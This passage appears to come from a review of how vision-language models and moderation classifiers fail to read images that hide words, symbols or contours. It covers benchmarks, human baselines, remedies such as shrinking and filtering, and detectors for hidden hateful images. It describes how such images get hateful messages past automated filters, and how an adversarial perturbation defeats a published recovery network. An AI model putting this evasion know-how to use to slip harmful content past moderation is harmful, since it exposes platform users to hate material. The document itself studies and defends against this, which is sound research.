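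The probes for individual characters did better when they read only the patches that the hidden strokes passed through, reaching 77 percent at the same stage of the encoder. Some of the missing information is therefore available to a probe that is told where the strokes are. Peng and colleagues then trained the model on hidden text, which raised its score on the moderation images from 26.50 to 88.61 without any change to the images. The images therefore contain enough information for even a small model to learn to use.

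### Scene elements, spliced writing and coloured stripes

Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They arranged scene elements into shapes that human annotators detected easily but leading VLMs struggled to recognise. Their dataset, IllusionBench, is not an earlier version of IllusionBench+, which tests classic illusions.

Models also have trouble reading text that is in plain view but has been cut up or overlapped. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut the characters of 100 Chinese four-character idioms in half and joined halves of different characters together. They also split 100 eight-letter English words in two and printed one half over the other, so that, for example, "hard" in red overlapped "ware" in green. Ten native readers scored 100 percent, but no model got more than 5.2 percent of the idioms exactly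 right or more than about 20 percent of the English words.

The better of the two English prompts told the models that the halves were "diagonally fused together", which does not describe two overlapping words in different colours. A more accurate description might have helped more. Some words were much easier than others. Across all models and prompts, the success rate was 55.6 percent for "keyboard" and zero for "hardware". The letters of "hardware" overlap more, which suggests the models had trouble separating the strokes.

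In *Spatial Colour Mixing Illusions as a Perception Stress Test for Vision-Language Models*, Basoc, Cosma and Radoi (2026) hid ordinary photographs behind eight patterns of stripes or small blocks. One pattern replaces each part of a photo with black, white and a strong colour that together add up to the original colour. From a distance, the eye blends them, much as it blends the red, green and blue dots of a screen.

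Nine open models identified nearly all the animals in the undistorted photos but only about half after the mildest distortions. Using a larger language model did not reliably improve accuracy. The three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 performed almost identically on this test, and all three use the same vision encoder, so the weakness is probably in the encoder. Some answers mentioned an illusion but still named the wrong animal. This resembles the invented second texts in İncidelen and colleagues' experiment, because in both cases the model indicated that there was something to find.

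### How good the human scores are

A hidden image is a fair test of a model only if people can read it, and the studies varied widely in how carefully they checked this.

| Test | People | Viewing conditions | What they knew | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC-Bench text, checked later by Peng and colleagues | 2 | Squinting allowed | Not stated | 35.7% |
| IlluChar, by Tu and colleagues | 10 | No time limit, free to move | Not stated | 99.0% in scenes |
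| Hidden words, phrases and animals, by Pu and colleagues | 7 | Not stated | The type of answer | 80 to 89% |
| Shaded text, by İncidelen and colleagues | 10, two per image | No limit on time or distance | That there could be several texts | 96.3% |
| Moderation images, by Peng and colleagues | 6 | Not stated | Not stated | 98.6 out of 100 |
| Spliced and overlaid writing, by Zhang and colleagues | 10 | Not stated | Not stated | 100% |
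| Colour patterns, by Basoc and colleagues | 61 | 3 seconds, at most 60 cm away | A list of possible animals | Well above the models' average |

The first row suggests that the gap between people and models on HC-Bench's hidden text is smaller than *SemVink* implies. *SemVink* states that people resolve such images instinctively but reports no human scores. When two readers tried, they recovered the hidden text in only about 20 of the 56 images on average, or about 36 percent, compared with 5 percent for models in *SemVink*. Two readers is a very small sample, and half of the texts are in non-Latin scripts that they may not have known. The model that Peng and colleagues trained read 44.6 percent, more than the readers did.

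IlluChar has the most informative human data because Tu and colleagues tested the same ten people twice. With unlimited time, all ten squinted or moved back without being told to. When each image appeared for only one second, their accuracy fell to 60.0 percent. That is still more than twice the best model's average on either kind of background, so lacking the chance to adjust their view doesn't fully explain the models' failure. But about 40 points of the human score depend on that chance, so comparing people who have unlimited time with a model that receives one fixed file measures both vision and the freedom to look again.

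Image selection also raised people's scores. Tu and colleagues removed 5.5 percent of their images because the characters had become unrecognisable, and all of these were realistic scenes. If the percentage refers to the whole set, they removed about one in six of the realistic scenes. This is reasonable in a test of what people can see and models can't, but it means that people's 99 percent accuracy applies only to the images that were kept.

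Pu and colleagues also screened out unrecognisable images, and their human results come from small samples. Seven people each answered five questions of each type, so the 80 percent for hidden animals is 28 correct answers out of 35. In a second experiment, people had to pick out every picture with a particular hidden animal from a grid of nine. They got the whole grid right only 32 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for hidden words. This scoring is strict, since someone who judges each picture correctly 88 percent of the time would get a whole grid right about 32 percent of the time (0.88⁹). The three models tested got no grid of either kind right.

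Participants in İncidelen and colleagues' study saw the images at both 512 and 64 pixels. Anyone who saw the small version first could have read the shaded text there and then recognised it in the large one, so the 96.3 percent score may overstate how well people read the large image alone. Zhang and colleagues report a perfect score, which they elsewhere call "near-perfect", but it is hard to assess without the viewing conditions. In Pu and colleagues' test, people solved 62.86 percent of the easier fused Chinese idioms, although those packed all four characters into one.

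Basoc and colleagues ran the strictest comparison. Their participants had three seconds per picture, could not step back and, like the models, chose from a fixed list. People were well above the models' average accuracy, and their accuracy fell more slowly as the distortion increased. Of the comparisons, this one is also the least like a hidden-word test, because a photograph of a familiar animal fills the whole picture.

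### Models that can edit the image themselves

A model with access to image-editing code could in principle blur an image, much as a person does by squinting. Among these teams, only Basoc and colleagues tested this, giving GPT-5-mini a tool for running code and showing it animal photos with the black, white and colour block pattern. Using the tool was optional in one condition and required in another. Neither condition improved the model's accuracy, although blurring or shrinking the images beforehand had helped a different model with the same pattern.

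Basoc and colleagues conclude that the model did not recognise when its perception was unreliable. That could explain why an optional code tool made no difference, but not why requiring the model to use it also made no difference. A model that has to run code doesn't need to detect a problem first, but it still needs to choose an operation that reveals the animal, which GPT-5-mini apparently didn't do.

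Cropping is the more common tool, but it helps with small details. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) found that dividing real photographs into up to nine tiles, each showing a small area at higher resolution, raised the accuracy of Claude and Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points on questions that depend on such details. A hidden word that spans the whole picture needs to be seen whole, at lower resolution, and tiling would cut it up. GPT-5-mini dates from August 2025, and none of the teams that tested hidden images gave such tools to a newer model.

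## Experiments that change the image before the model reads it

A model may fail to read a hidden word because the word is too faint to recover or because the model doesn't use the information it receives. Researchers can test this by shrinking or blurring the image and asking again. Software makes the altered copy entirely from the original, so the copy contains no new information about the word. If the model can read the word in the copy but not in the original, the original contained the necessary information and the model failed to use it.

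### Shrinking the picture

*SemVink* tested the simplest change, shrinking the image. The HC-Bench pictures are 512 to 1,440 pixels wide or high. Reducing them to between 32 and 128 pixels raised the scores of 11 models from almost zero to between 91 and 100 percent on each half of the set. The abstract reports a result above 99 percent, but only five of the models reach that figure when their scores on the two halves are averaged. The other six average between 93 and 98 percent.

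Changing the brightness and contrast, the paper's way of imitating squinting, did not help. On a picture hiding the words "New York", all five models tested failed at three such settings but succeeded when the picture was shrunk to 32–128 pixels.

Two later teams also shrank the images but got much lower scores. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) shrank 84 HC-Bench images to five widths and showed them to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the successor to a model that had scored 96 to 100 percent. Asked SemVink's questions, it named 18 to 29 percent of the objects and 29 to 57 percent of the Latin-script words, depending on the width. Peng and colleagues tested newer models on the hidden text. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the unmodified models, reading 33.9 percent at one-eighth of the original image size. GPT-6 Astra read 12.5 percent.

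Different marking rules explain some of the gap for objects, because SemVink's human judges accepted a general category, while Liu and colleagues' software often required a specific name. They don't explain the gap for words, where SemVink also required an exact match. A more likely reason is that SemVink used a follow-up question that named the hidden content. If the scores for shrunken images include answers to that question, they partly measure whether the model agreed with the answer it was given. Shrinking clearly helps, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B read only 3.6 percent of the words at full size, but the near-perfect scores are not a good guide to how well shrinking works elsewhere.

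### Why fine texture gets in the way

Tu and colleagues explain the failure by what they call high-frequency attention bias: fine background texture draws the model's attention away from coarse hidden shapes. They began by measuring how much fine and coarse detail the images contain. A Fourier transform F describes a picture as a sum of waves, with u and v counting the cycles across its height and width. The energy at frequency r is

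E(r) = Σ |F(u, v)|², over all waves with r ≤ √(u² + v²) < r + 1

Images with hidden characters had far more energy at middle frequencies (r from 300 to 400) and high ones (500 and above) than the same characters on plain white. Almost any photograph would too, so this measurement shows which frequencies the texture occupies but not that the texture causes the failure.

Tu and colleagues took the fifth of the image that received the most attention and calculated how much of it lay on the characters. The share was nearly all of it for plain characters and 59.6 percent for hidden ones. For hidden characters, it rose to 73.7 percent as they filtered out more of the fine detail, and to 88.3 percent with their full method, which also shrinks the picture. The 88.3 percent figure is harder to compare with the others because the full method surrounds the picture with blank canvas.

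These percentages come from CLIP's vision encoder, a type of encoder that many VLMs use. Tu and colleagues found the same trend in the attention of Qwen3-VL-8B and, by an indirect method, in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In both models, accuracy recovered along with attention. That fits their explanation, but filtering changes the image as well as the attention, so the experiment can't show that the shift in attention restores accuracy.

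Shrinking an image removes fine detail, but it also reduces the number of image vectors the model has to search. Peng and colleagues tried to separate the two effects on their real moderation images, using Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives the model's transcription scores out of 100.

| Image vectors | Without blurring | With blurring |
|---|---|---|
| About 400 | 26.4 | 39.3 |
| 64 | 29.2 | 67.0 |

Reducing the number of vectors alone made little difference. Blurring helped much more, and combining the two helped most, but the blur was also stronger in that condition, so the table doesn't cleanly separate the effects. Changing contrast alone gave much smaller gains, which is consistent with SemVink's failed attempts at squinting.

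SemVink attributes the failure to redundancy instead. It reports about 1,000 near-identical image vectors for a full-size picture and about 10 for a shrunken one. But a picture shrunk to 128 pixels square and cut into 28-pixel patches yields only about 25 vectors in total, so the drop in repeats may simply reflect the smaller number of vectors.

### Several scales at once

A single reduction suits only some hidden characters. It may leave too much texture around a large one and destroy a small one. Tu and colleagues' method, the Strategy of Multi-Scale Perception (SMSP), therefore makes three copies of the picture at different strengths:

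1. Remove every wave above a cut-off frequency, which is λ times half the picture's shorter side.
2. Shrink the result by a factor s.
3. Paste it in the centre of a white canvas as large as the original.
4. Repeat with milder settings, then give the model the original and all three copies.

The strongest setting is λ = 0.012 and s = 0.1, and the mildest is λ = 0.05 and s = 0.4. The middle values are the geometric means, about 0.024 and 0.2. For a picture 1,000 pixels square, the strongest filter keeps waves of up to 500 × 0.012 = 6 cycles per image, so the finest remaining light-dark cycle is about 167 pixels wide. The mildest filter keeps up to 25 cycles per image, so its finest cycle is 40 pixels wide.

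The method then shrinks the picture to 100 pixels, which can still carry 50 cycles, so shrinking removes almost nothing that the filter has left. Qwen3-VL-8B read 77.2 percent of the large characters with the full method, 42.8 percent without shrinking, and 31.8 percent without the filter. Shrinking probably helps because it fits the letter into fewer patches. A letter that spans about 19 rows of patches at full size spans only two or three at a tenth of the size, so each patch contains a recognisable part of it.

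With SMSP, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on all the hidden characters in IlluChar rose from 13.0 to 84.0 percent. The other models also improved, but by very different amounts. In realistic scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 77.2 percent and the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B reached 82.4, while GPT-5.2 reached 50.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 41.9. Which copy helped more depended on the size of the characters. Given the original and only the strongest copy, Qwen3-VL-8B read 76.1 percent of the large characters and 47.0 percent of the small ones. With only the mildest copy instead, it read 15.1 percent of the large characters and 88.0 percent of the small ones.

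Telling the models to imagine squinting and viewing the picture from far away, which doesn't blur the image itself, had almost no effect. In Tu and colleagues' test, Qwen3-VL-8B's score in realistic scenes went from 3.8 to 3.9 percent.

### Recovering the hidden pattern

Liu and colleagues tested these methods on a harder benchmark, FreqBlind. They made its 6,000 images by hiding 50 contours of animals and objects and 50 four-letter strings, each in 20 scenes at three conditioning strengths. Half the strings are real words and half are pronounceable non-words.

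They also tried a different remedy. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to work backwards from the finished scene to the greyscale pattern that its maker gave ControlNet, which they call the control field. They generated 12,000 scenes from known patterns and trained the network on 9,600 of them to minimise

L = L_rec + 0.25 · L_grad + 0.5 · L_edge

L_rec compares the grey values of the predicted and true patterns, L_grad compares how sharply their brightness changes, and L_edge checks whether the edges are in the right places. The network outputs the pattern without the scene, and a VLM then names what the pattern shows. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the VLM for every method, and it got the following percentages correct.

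| What the model received | Contours | Faintest contours | Words and non-words | Faintest words and non-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 6.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| A copy 40 pixels wide | 19.4 | 2.8 | 53.6 | 9.1 |
| SMSP's four images | 33.3 | 12.7 | 63.4 | 17.6 |
| The recovered pattern | 60.2 | 45.4 | 61.6 | 28.3 |

The network's advantage is mainly on contours, especially faint ones. SMSP did about as well on words overall, and at the highest strength it scored 92.3 percent to the network's 81.5. The network's score also depends on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that reads the recovered patterns, which named only 78 percent of the contours even when given the true patterns.

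The improvement seems to come from removing the scene altogether. When Liu and colleagues trained the same network to keep the scene and make the pattern more visible, accuracy on the faintest contours was 13.3 percent, compared with 45.4 percent when the network removed the scene. Some of these contours may be too faint for people as well. The faintest images have a conditioning strength of 1.0, below the 1.2 that people needed in HC-Bench, but strengths don't compare well between sets, and FreqBlind has no human scores.

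The network's accuracy depends on how the image was made. It was trained on images made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a ControlNet version called QR Code Monster. On new images from that combination, it scored 63.8 percent on contours, compared with 37.6 percent for SMSP. When only the ControlNet version changed, to one called QR Code, the network scored 4.8 percent and SMSP scored 22.6 percent. Stronger conditioning hardly helped, so the drop wasn't simply due to the patterns being too faint. The network had apparently learned how one tool hides a pattern, while filtering relies only on the pattern being coarser than the scene.

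Ordinary compression, noise and resizing changed the network's accuracy on faint contours by at most 2 percentage points. But Liu and colleagues cut its accuracy from 43.3 to 9.0 percent by using the network's weights to design image changes of at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. They have published the weights, so an attacker could do the same.

### What word knowledge adds

Models succeed on hidden words partly because they know which words exist. Liu and colleagues replaced 25 real words with non-word anagrams in the same font and made 1,500 images of each kind. Accuracy fell by 34.8 points for the shrunken copies, 31.8 for the recovered patterns and 23.2 for SMSP. A model that makes out S, A and L can guess "SALT", but knowing real words doesn't help it guess "TLAS" from similar fragments. Rearranging the letters also changes the overall shape of the string, so word knowledge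 may not account for the whole drop.

Peng and colleagues also saw language influence the guesses. For one hidden Chinese character, Qwen3.5-9B's alternative guesses were similar-sounding characters. When the researchers added a shrunken copy of the image, its alternatives were similar-looking characters instead.

Tests with ordinary words therefore probably overstate how well these remedies would recover usernames or unfamiliar web addresses, which the moderation images often contain. When the model fills gaps by guessing, it can also turn an unusual string into a common word without any sign that it guessed.

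### Where the model loses the information

The image edits show that the information is in the file, but not which part of the model fails to use it. Peng and colleagues partly answered this by training one copy of Qwen3.5-9B to match the word-by-word probabilities of a second copy that also received a shrunken image and the correct text. After training, the first copy needed only the original image. Training only the language model raised its score on the moderation images from 26.50 to 29.25, while training only the vision encoder raised it to 71.12. So most of the problem, at least in this model, is in how the encoder represents the picture.

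Tu and colleagues had fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,500 hidden-character images, but its accuracy rose only from 11.6 to 22.9 percent, with little or no gain on other hidden patterns. They concluded that training alone could not reliably produce such improvements. Peng and colleagues' result shows that that conclusion was too broad, since even their conventional fine-tuning reached 72.47.

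Competing detail isn't always the main difficulty. In *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) built images of fogged mirrors in which someone seems to have wiped an object-shaped opening that shows an unrelated scene. They added the elements one at a time and tested eight image-recognition networks at each step. One, DINOv2, recognised 54.2 percent of the shapes when they were placed in the mirror. Heavy fog over plain grey, with no competing scene, cut this to 15.0 percent, and the complete image cut it to 6.5 percent.

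The networks still held some information about the shapes. A probe trained on plain shapes recognised at most 12 percent of the objects in the finished images, but one trained on the finished images recognised up to 36 percent. Guessing among the 100 categories would give 1 percent. Recent VLMs and people also did this task, choosing from ten options. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 79.3 percent right, GPT-6 Luna 51.6 percent and people 69.9 percent. Some current models can therefore recognise a coarse shape despite misleading detail, though the list of options made this easier than finding a hidden word.

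### Editing classic illusions

An altered Müller-Lyer figure still looks familiar, which prompts the model to give a memorized answer, so blurring the image would not help. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) traces this to the training data, in which nearly every picture that looks like an illusion really is one. An edit can help by removing the familiar look or making the real difference obvious.

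Zha and colleagues did both for a competition at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. Their program uses keywords in the question to identify one of seven types of illusion, then applies an edit designed for that type. For the Ebbinghaus figure, it keeps only the two circles being compared, mirrors one half of the picture and overlays it, half-transparent, on the other half. The circles then coincide if they are the same size, and otherwise a ring is visible. For the Poggendorff figure, in which a bar interrupts a slanting line, it extends the visible part of the line across the bar with dashes.

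With these edits, tailored prompts and a majority vote over five answers, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 98.57 percent of the original illusions and 82.38 percent of the altered ones in the 630 official test images, an average of 90.48 percent. The edits had to suit the illusion. General sharpening and contrast enhancement reached only 74.51 percent on the 63 images where the full system scored 98.41 percent.

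This success is weaker evidence about the model's vision than the shrinking experiments are, because a program that fits a line and extends it has done most of the comparison, and the model only has to report whether two lines meet. Some of the gain also comes from the prompts. For the Müller-Lyer figure, Zha and colleagues left the image unedited and told the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference was "truly dramatic". That instruction works when the test contains only large differences, but it would make the model miss a small one.

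The competition's results are also unclear, because two teams each report coming second. Zha and colleagues report finishing half a point behind the winner. *Beyond Shortcuts* (2026), by the other team, gives a leaderboard with a top score of 71.67 percent and the team's entry second at 69.05. The two accounts may describe different stages of the competition.

### What each remedy requires and costs

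All of these remedies depend on knowing something about the image in advance. Chen and Soydaner (2026) point out in *Now You See the Hate* that no single filter is best for every picture.

| Remedy | What the defender must know | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| One shrunken copy | Roughly how large the hidden content is | False reports on 10.5% of ordinary photographs |
| SMSP | The likely range of sizes | Nearly three times the input, a third more time and false reports on 9.0% of photographs |
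| Recovery network | Which tools made the image | 5% more time and false reports on 5.3% of photographs |
| Extra training | Examples of hidden text with the right answers | 3 points on questions about documents and 1.3 on diagrams |
| Edits for classic illusions | Which illusion it is and what to compare | Five answers per image; effect on ordinary images not tested |

A defender must also decide whether to tell the model that something is hidden. In the main FreqBlind test, the model was told. When Liu and colleagues allowed the answer "none", accuracy on the faintest contours fell from 45.4 to 36.3 percent for the recovery network and from 12.7 to 3.9 percent for SMSP. The false reports in the table come from the prompt that allowed "none", which still began by stating that the picture contained a hidden pattern.

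A VLM that received only a filtered copy of each image would do badly at most other tasks. When Tu and colleagues left the original out of SMSP, accuracy on one set of factual questions about images fell from 47.5 to 5.0 percent. With the original included, accuracy was 46.5 percent, and scores on two other general benchmarks changed by 3 points or less. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) removed only the finest band of detail from the image vectors inside a model, and performance fell most on reading text and charts.

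Keeping the original image doesn't always protect accuracy on other tasks, however. When Peng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B an extra copy of each image at one-eighth size, its score on the moderation images more than doubled, to 58.96, but its accuracy on questions about diagrams fell from 86.66 to 52.36 percent. Its accuracy on questions about documents barely changed. SMSP's white margins could also reduce accuracy, since *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) found that blank padding spread a small Qwen model's attention over the empty areas and made its answers worse.

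False reports matter most where hidden images are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploaded photographs hide a faint contour. At the rates Liu and colleagues measured, a model using the recovery network would correctly identify about 36 of the 100 and report hidden content in about 5,300 photographs that have none.

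## Tests of content moderation on hidden hateful images

Social networks use automated filters to find hateful uploaded pictures. If a filter detects only the visible scene in a hidden image, a hateful message can get past it and reach people who know to squint. Researchers have tested how often filters miss these messages, and some results show that people miss them too.

### Hidden hate in circulation

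*For the Lulz?* (Cauberghs, 2023) documented ordinary-looking scenes, posted on the message board 4chan in autumn 2023, that concealed an antisemitic caricature, Nazi symbols, portraits of Hitler and slogans. *Propaganda for Fun*, by the ADL, an American organisation that monitors antisemitism, gives further examples from Telegram, Gab, X and TikTok, and describes 4chan guides to making them. In April 2024, a white supremacist group rented three billboards near Detroit, one of which showed a mountain range with what appears to be Hitler's face in it. The billboard company apologised and said the messages had been "discreet enough to make it past the company's filters". It is unclear whether those filters were software or staff.

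Nobody has measured how common these images are. Antisemitism Policy Trust's *Detecting Deepfakes* found hidden patterns in 12 of 51 AI-made items collected in May 2024, and eight of the 12 contained the same caricature. But the collectors searched for antisemitic and Israel-related deepfakes, so the share can't be used to estimate how common hidden patterns are in ordinary uploads. Hidden images also serve other purposes, such as concealing web addresses and contact details, as in Peng and colleagues' moderation images.

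### Six classifiers and nine VLMs

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, ran the main test of moderation systems. They took 62 hateful messages (23 words or phrases and 39 pictures of symbols) and used an image generator to hide each one in 30 scenes. Three annotators judged that 1,571 of the resulting 1,860 images carried the message. These form the Hateful Illusion dataset, with 604 images hiding words and 967 hiding symbols.

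Six moderation classifiers, which label an image as safe or unsafe without a prompt, then classified the images. Four were commercial services from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The best classifier, the open-source Q16, flagged 20.9 percent of the hidden words and 24.5 percent of the hidden symbols. Nine VLMs did worse. The best of them, the open model LLaVA-Next, scored 10.2 percent on words and 9.0 percent on symbols.

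A low score can mean that a system didn't detect the message or that it detected the message but didn't classify it as hateful. Qu and colleagues also tested each system on the 62 messages shown plainly, which makes it possible to separate the two failures. The table gives the percentage of images each system flagged. The VLM figures are averages over three prompts that asked for a direct yes or no.

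| System | Plain words | Hidden words | Plain symbols | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 69.6 | 20.9 | 84.6 | 24.5 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65.2 | 3.3 | 23.1 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft, image and text | 21.7 | 0.2 | 43.6 | 0.2 |
| Microsoft, image only | 0 | 0 | 12.8 | 0.9 |
| Google SafeSearch | 0 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI Omni | 4.3 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 2.3 | 100 | 3.2 |
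| Gemini 2 | 87.0 | 3.0 | 89.7 | 4.3 |

OpenAI's Omni missed 22 of the 23 plain words and 38 of the 39 plain symbols. Its near-zero scores on hidden messages are therefore almost no evidence about its perception, because it would probably have missed the same messages in plain form. Only the drop in score from plain to hidden messages measures perception, and that drop can be large only if a system catches plain messages. On words, Q16's score fell by 48.7 points and Gemini 2's by 84. GPT-4o's perfect scores on plain messages are partly due to how the messages were selected, since Qu and colleagues had used GPT-4o to screen the candidates and dropped the eight it did not call hateful.

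Even Q16's remaining score overstates how well it detected hateful content. Qu and colleagues also tested the systems on images that hid harmless digits, and Q16 flagged 17 percent of those. It seems to flag hidden images in general, and a hateful message raised the rate by only 4 to 8 points. The evidence for detection by LLaVA-Next looks even weaker. Its best result came from a prompt that told the model to blur the picture, shrink it and increase its colour contrast, none of which the model could do. LLaVA-Next flagged 9 percent of the harmless digits, about the same as its rate for hateful images in that result, although it isn't clear that the same prompt produced both figures.

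The results on hidden digits help rule out the possibility that VLMs saw the messages but declined to discuss them, since a model has no reason to refuse to name a digit. When Qu and colleagues asked the models what was hidden, the best score on digits was 9.5 percent, from Gemini 2.

### What the annotators missed

The three annotators worked in two rounds. In the first, they recorded whether they could immediately see a message in the original image. If they couldn't, they then looked at blurred or zoomed-out copies. Each case was decided by majority vote.

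| When people saw the message | Hidden words | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|
| At first look | 248 images | 783 images |
| Only in the second round | 356 images | 184 images |
| Never (left out of the dataset) | 86 images | 203 images |

The annotators missed 356 of the 604 hidden words (59 percent) at first glance. They missed 19 percent of the symbols, but the researchers had embedded the symbols more strongly.

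The annotators were well placed to spot a message because they belonged to the research team, knew that the images might hide something and had the list of possible messages. A moderator who sees the same image among ordinary photographs has none of these advantages and would presumably miss more messages.

People and models differ less on this test than they first appear to. The dataset contains only messages that people eventually saw, so people get a perfect score by definition. But they needed an altered copy for a third of the images, while the models' main scores come from the originals alone. When Qu and colleagues blurred the images and then increased their contrast, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 3 to 70 percent and Q16's from 21 to 82 percent. On the fainter messages, people and models failed in much the same way and benefited from much the same help.

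The clearest evidence that people and models see these images differently comes from the other 1,031 images, in which people saw the message immediately. Gemini 2 flagged 7.2 percent of the words and 5.4 percent of the symbols there, and GPT-4o flagged 5.3 and 4.0 percent. People have a large advantage on these images, but it doesn't extend to every image that a person can eventually read.

### Camouflaged words in social media posts

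Whether people know that something is hidden also matters in CamHarmTI, a set of more than 4,500 invented social media posts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, removed a key word from each harmful sentence and hid it in a picture, so the post is harmful only to someone who finds the word. In some pictures, objects such as seashells spell the word. In others, the whole scene or slightly darker shading forms the letters.

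| Share of hidden words read | Objects | Scene | Shading | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people told to look for words | 97.00% | 95.75% | 98.25% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 0.3% | 6.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4% | 0.3% | 3.8% | 98.7% |
| Grok 4 | 88.7% | 1.0% | 8.8% | 97.7% |

The small LLaVA-1.5-7B scored highest of the 12 VLMs on words formed by the scene, at 2.1 percent. The paper's abstract attributes that score to GPT-4o, but its results table does not. The models can read words made of seashells, so unusual lettering alone doesn't stop them.

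In a separate study, 114 people who didn't know that anything was hidden judged posts harmful 64 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the kind of picture and the device. This is thin evidence for Li and colleagues' interpretation that people pick up hidden words without being told. Each person saw only six posts, all harmful, so someone who called everything harmful would have scored 100 percent. Participants also didn't have to name the hidden word, and an unfinished sentence printed on a pleasant beach scene may look suspicious by itself. Some models evidently responded to something other than the word. LLaVA-1.5-13B classified 38.9 percent of the scene posts as harmful but identified only 0.4 percent of the words.

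Phone users scored higher than desktop users on all three kinds of picture. A small screen might help the way shrinking the image does, but with only 17 desktop users, the difference could be due to chance.

CamHarmTI controls for disagreement about what counts as harmful more carefully than the Hateful Illusion dataset does. Before testing a model, Li and colleagues gave it each sentence as text, with and without the key word, and kept only the posts where it called the complete sentence harmful and the incomplete one harmless. This screening still didn't fully separate failures to read the word from failures to judge the post harmful. GPT-4o read every word in the plain-text images but flagged only 73.2 percent of the images, perhaps because the test prompt had different rules from the screening prompt.

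The choice of images probably widens the gap between people and models. Li and colleagues favoured pictures whose text was hard for text-recognition software to find at full size but easier in a shrunken copy. They then checked by hand that people could read the text. This is a sensible way to collect successful camouflage, but the scores don't measure how often attempts at camouflage succeed.

After Li and colleagues trained only the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 500 posts of each kind, the model read 89.33 percent of the words formed by scenes, up from 0.51 percent. Training only the encoder's early layers worked nearly as well. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' finding that most of the problem lies in the encoder. All the test posts were harmful, so the test did not measure how many innocent posts the trained model would flag.

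### Matching images against known symbols

A moderation team usually has a list of the slurs and symbols it wants to catch. Chen and Soydaner use such a list in Adaptive View Retrieval, a detector they published in July 2026. It compares an uploaded image with a library of reference pictures, one for each known message:

1. Make seven views of the upload: the original, one with more contrast, one that traces edges, three that separate figure from background, and one with the fine detail removed.
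2. Make the same seven views of every reference picture.
3. Turn each view into a vector with CLIP's vision encoder and a small trained network.
4. Decide how much to trust each view of this particular upload.
5. Add up the similarities, weighted by that trust, and pick the reference picture with the highest total.

Apart from a scaling factor that doesn't affect the ranking, the total for reference picture j is

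S_j = Σ α_k · s_jk

where α_k is the weight on view k and s_jk is the similarity between the upload and the reference picture in that view. Suppose the detector puts 0.8 of its weight on the view without fine detail and 0.2 on the original. A symbol with similarities of 0.6 and 0.1 gets 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. A harmless digit with similarities of 0.3 and 0.5 gets 0.34, so the symbol wins, even though the digit matches the original view better.

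The detector reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2 percent on images from the Hateful Illusion dataset, the average of the 95.9 percent of hateful images it caught and the 90.6 percent of harmless digit images it let through. The same approach reached 79.5 percent when given only the original view. Fixed filters without training reached at most about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, because they exposed hidden messages but also caused false alarms. This is a reason for caution about the large gains Qu and colleagues got from blurring, because their false-alarm rates are for unaltered images.

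Most of the improvement came from using several views. Weighting all seven equally produced 89.1 percent, and choosing the weights for each image added about 4 points, which was not much more than the variation between training runs.

Across 1,170 test images, the detector missed 41 messages and raised 17 false alarms. It did worst on faint symbols, catching 90.3 percent of them, compared with at least 98 percent of clearer symbols and of words. In one miss, it relied mainly on the view without fine detail, mistook a faint hate symbol for a digit and passed the image as harmless.

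False alarms would matter more in practice than in this test. The error rates imply that about 990 of the test images were hateful and 180 harmless, but on a real platform most hidden images may well be harmless art. If 100 of 1,000 hidden images were hateful, the detector would catch about 96 of them and wrongly flag about 85 harmless ones. The digit images don't show how often it would wrongly flag ordinary photographs.

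The method's main weakness is that it can only name messages in its library, so it can't identify an unfamiliar slogan. Chen and Soydaner kept the test messages out of training, but a test picture could still show another version of a symbol used in training, because the 39 symbol pictures cover only 18 symbols. They acknowledge that accuracy drops when whole families of symbols are held out, but don't say by how much.

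Chen and Soydaner suggest that a platform could handle new threats by adding reference pictures, without retraining the whole system. That should help the detector name a new symbol but may not help block it, because a separate part of the detector decides whether an image is hateful, using only the combined views of the upload, not the matching reference picture. A platform could instead block any upload whose best match is on its blocklist, but the paper's accuracy figures don't measure how well that rule works.

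Matching can be as good as human vision when the list is complete. A fully trained version identified 96.0, 85.5 and 97.6 percent of the hidden items in three sets of images, where each image hides one of ten digits, garments or animals. Humans scored 96.7, 74.6 and 93.0 percent in earlier work.

### How platforms respond

Platforms' rules already cover much of this material. ADL judged that hidden hateful images probably violated existing hate policies, even where no rule mentioned AI-made pictures. According to CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), TikTok now states that its hate-speech rules apply to AI-made content, and Meta removes content that breaks its rules regardless of how it was made. German law treats banned symbols similarly. *Hakenkreuz-Vexierbild*, a German analysis of a picture puzzle containing a swastika, notes that how a publicly shared swastika was made doesn't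 affect its legal assessment.

Enforcement is much less even. CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors antisemitism online, tracked 307 AI-made antisemitic posts from January 2025 to February 2026. TikTok removed 88.2 percent of those on its platform, Meta 67 percent, YouTube 28.1 percent and X 20 percent. The posts that stayed up were typically implicit, relying on coded language, humour or stereotypes. These figures cover AI-made antisemitic posts in general. Hidden images are an extreme case of implicit content, so platforms might remove an even smaller share of them. Qu and colleagues reported the weaknesses they found to the platforms concerned.

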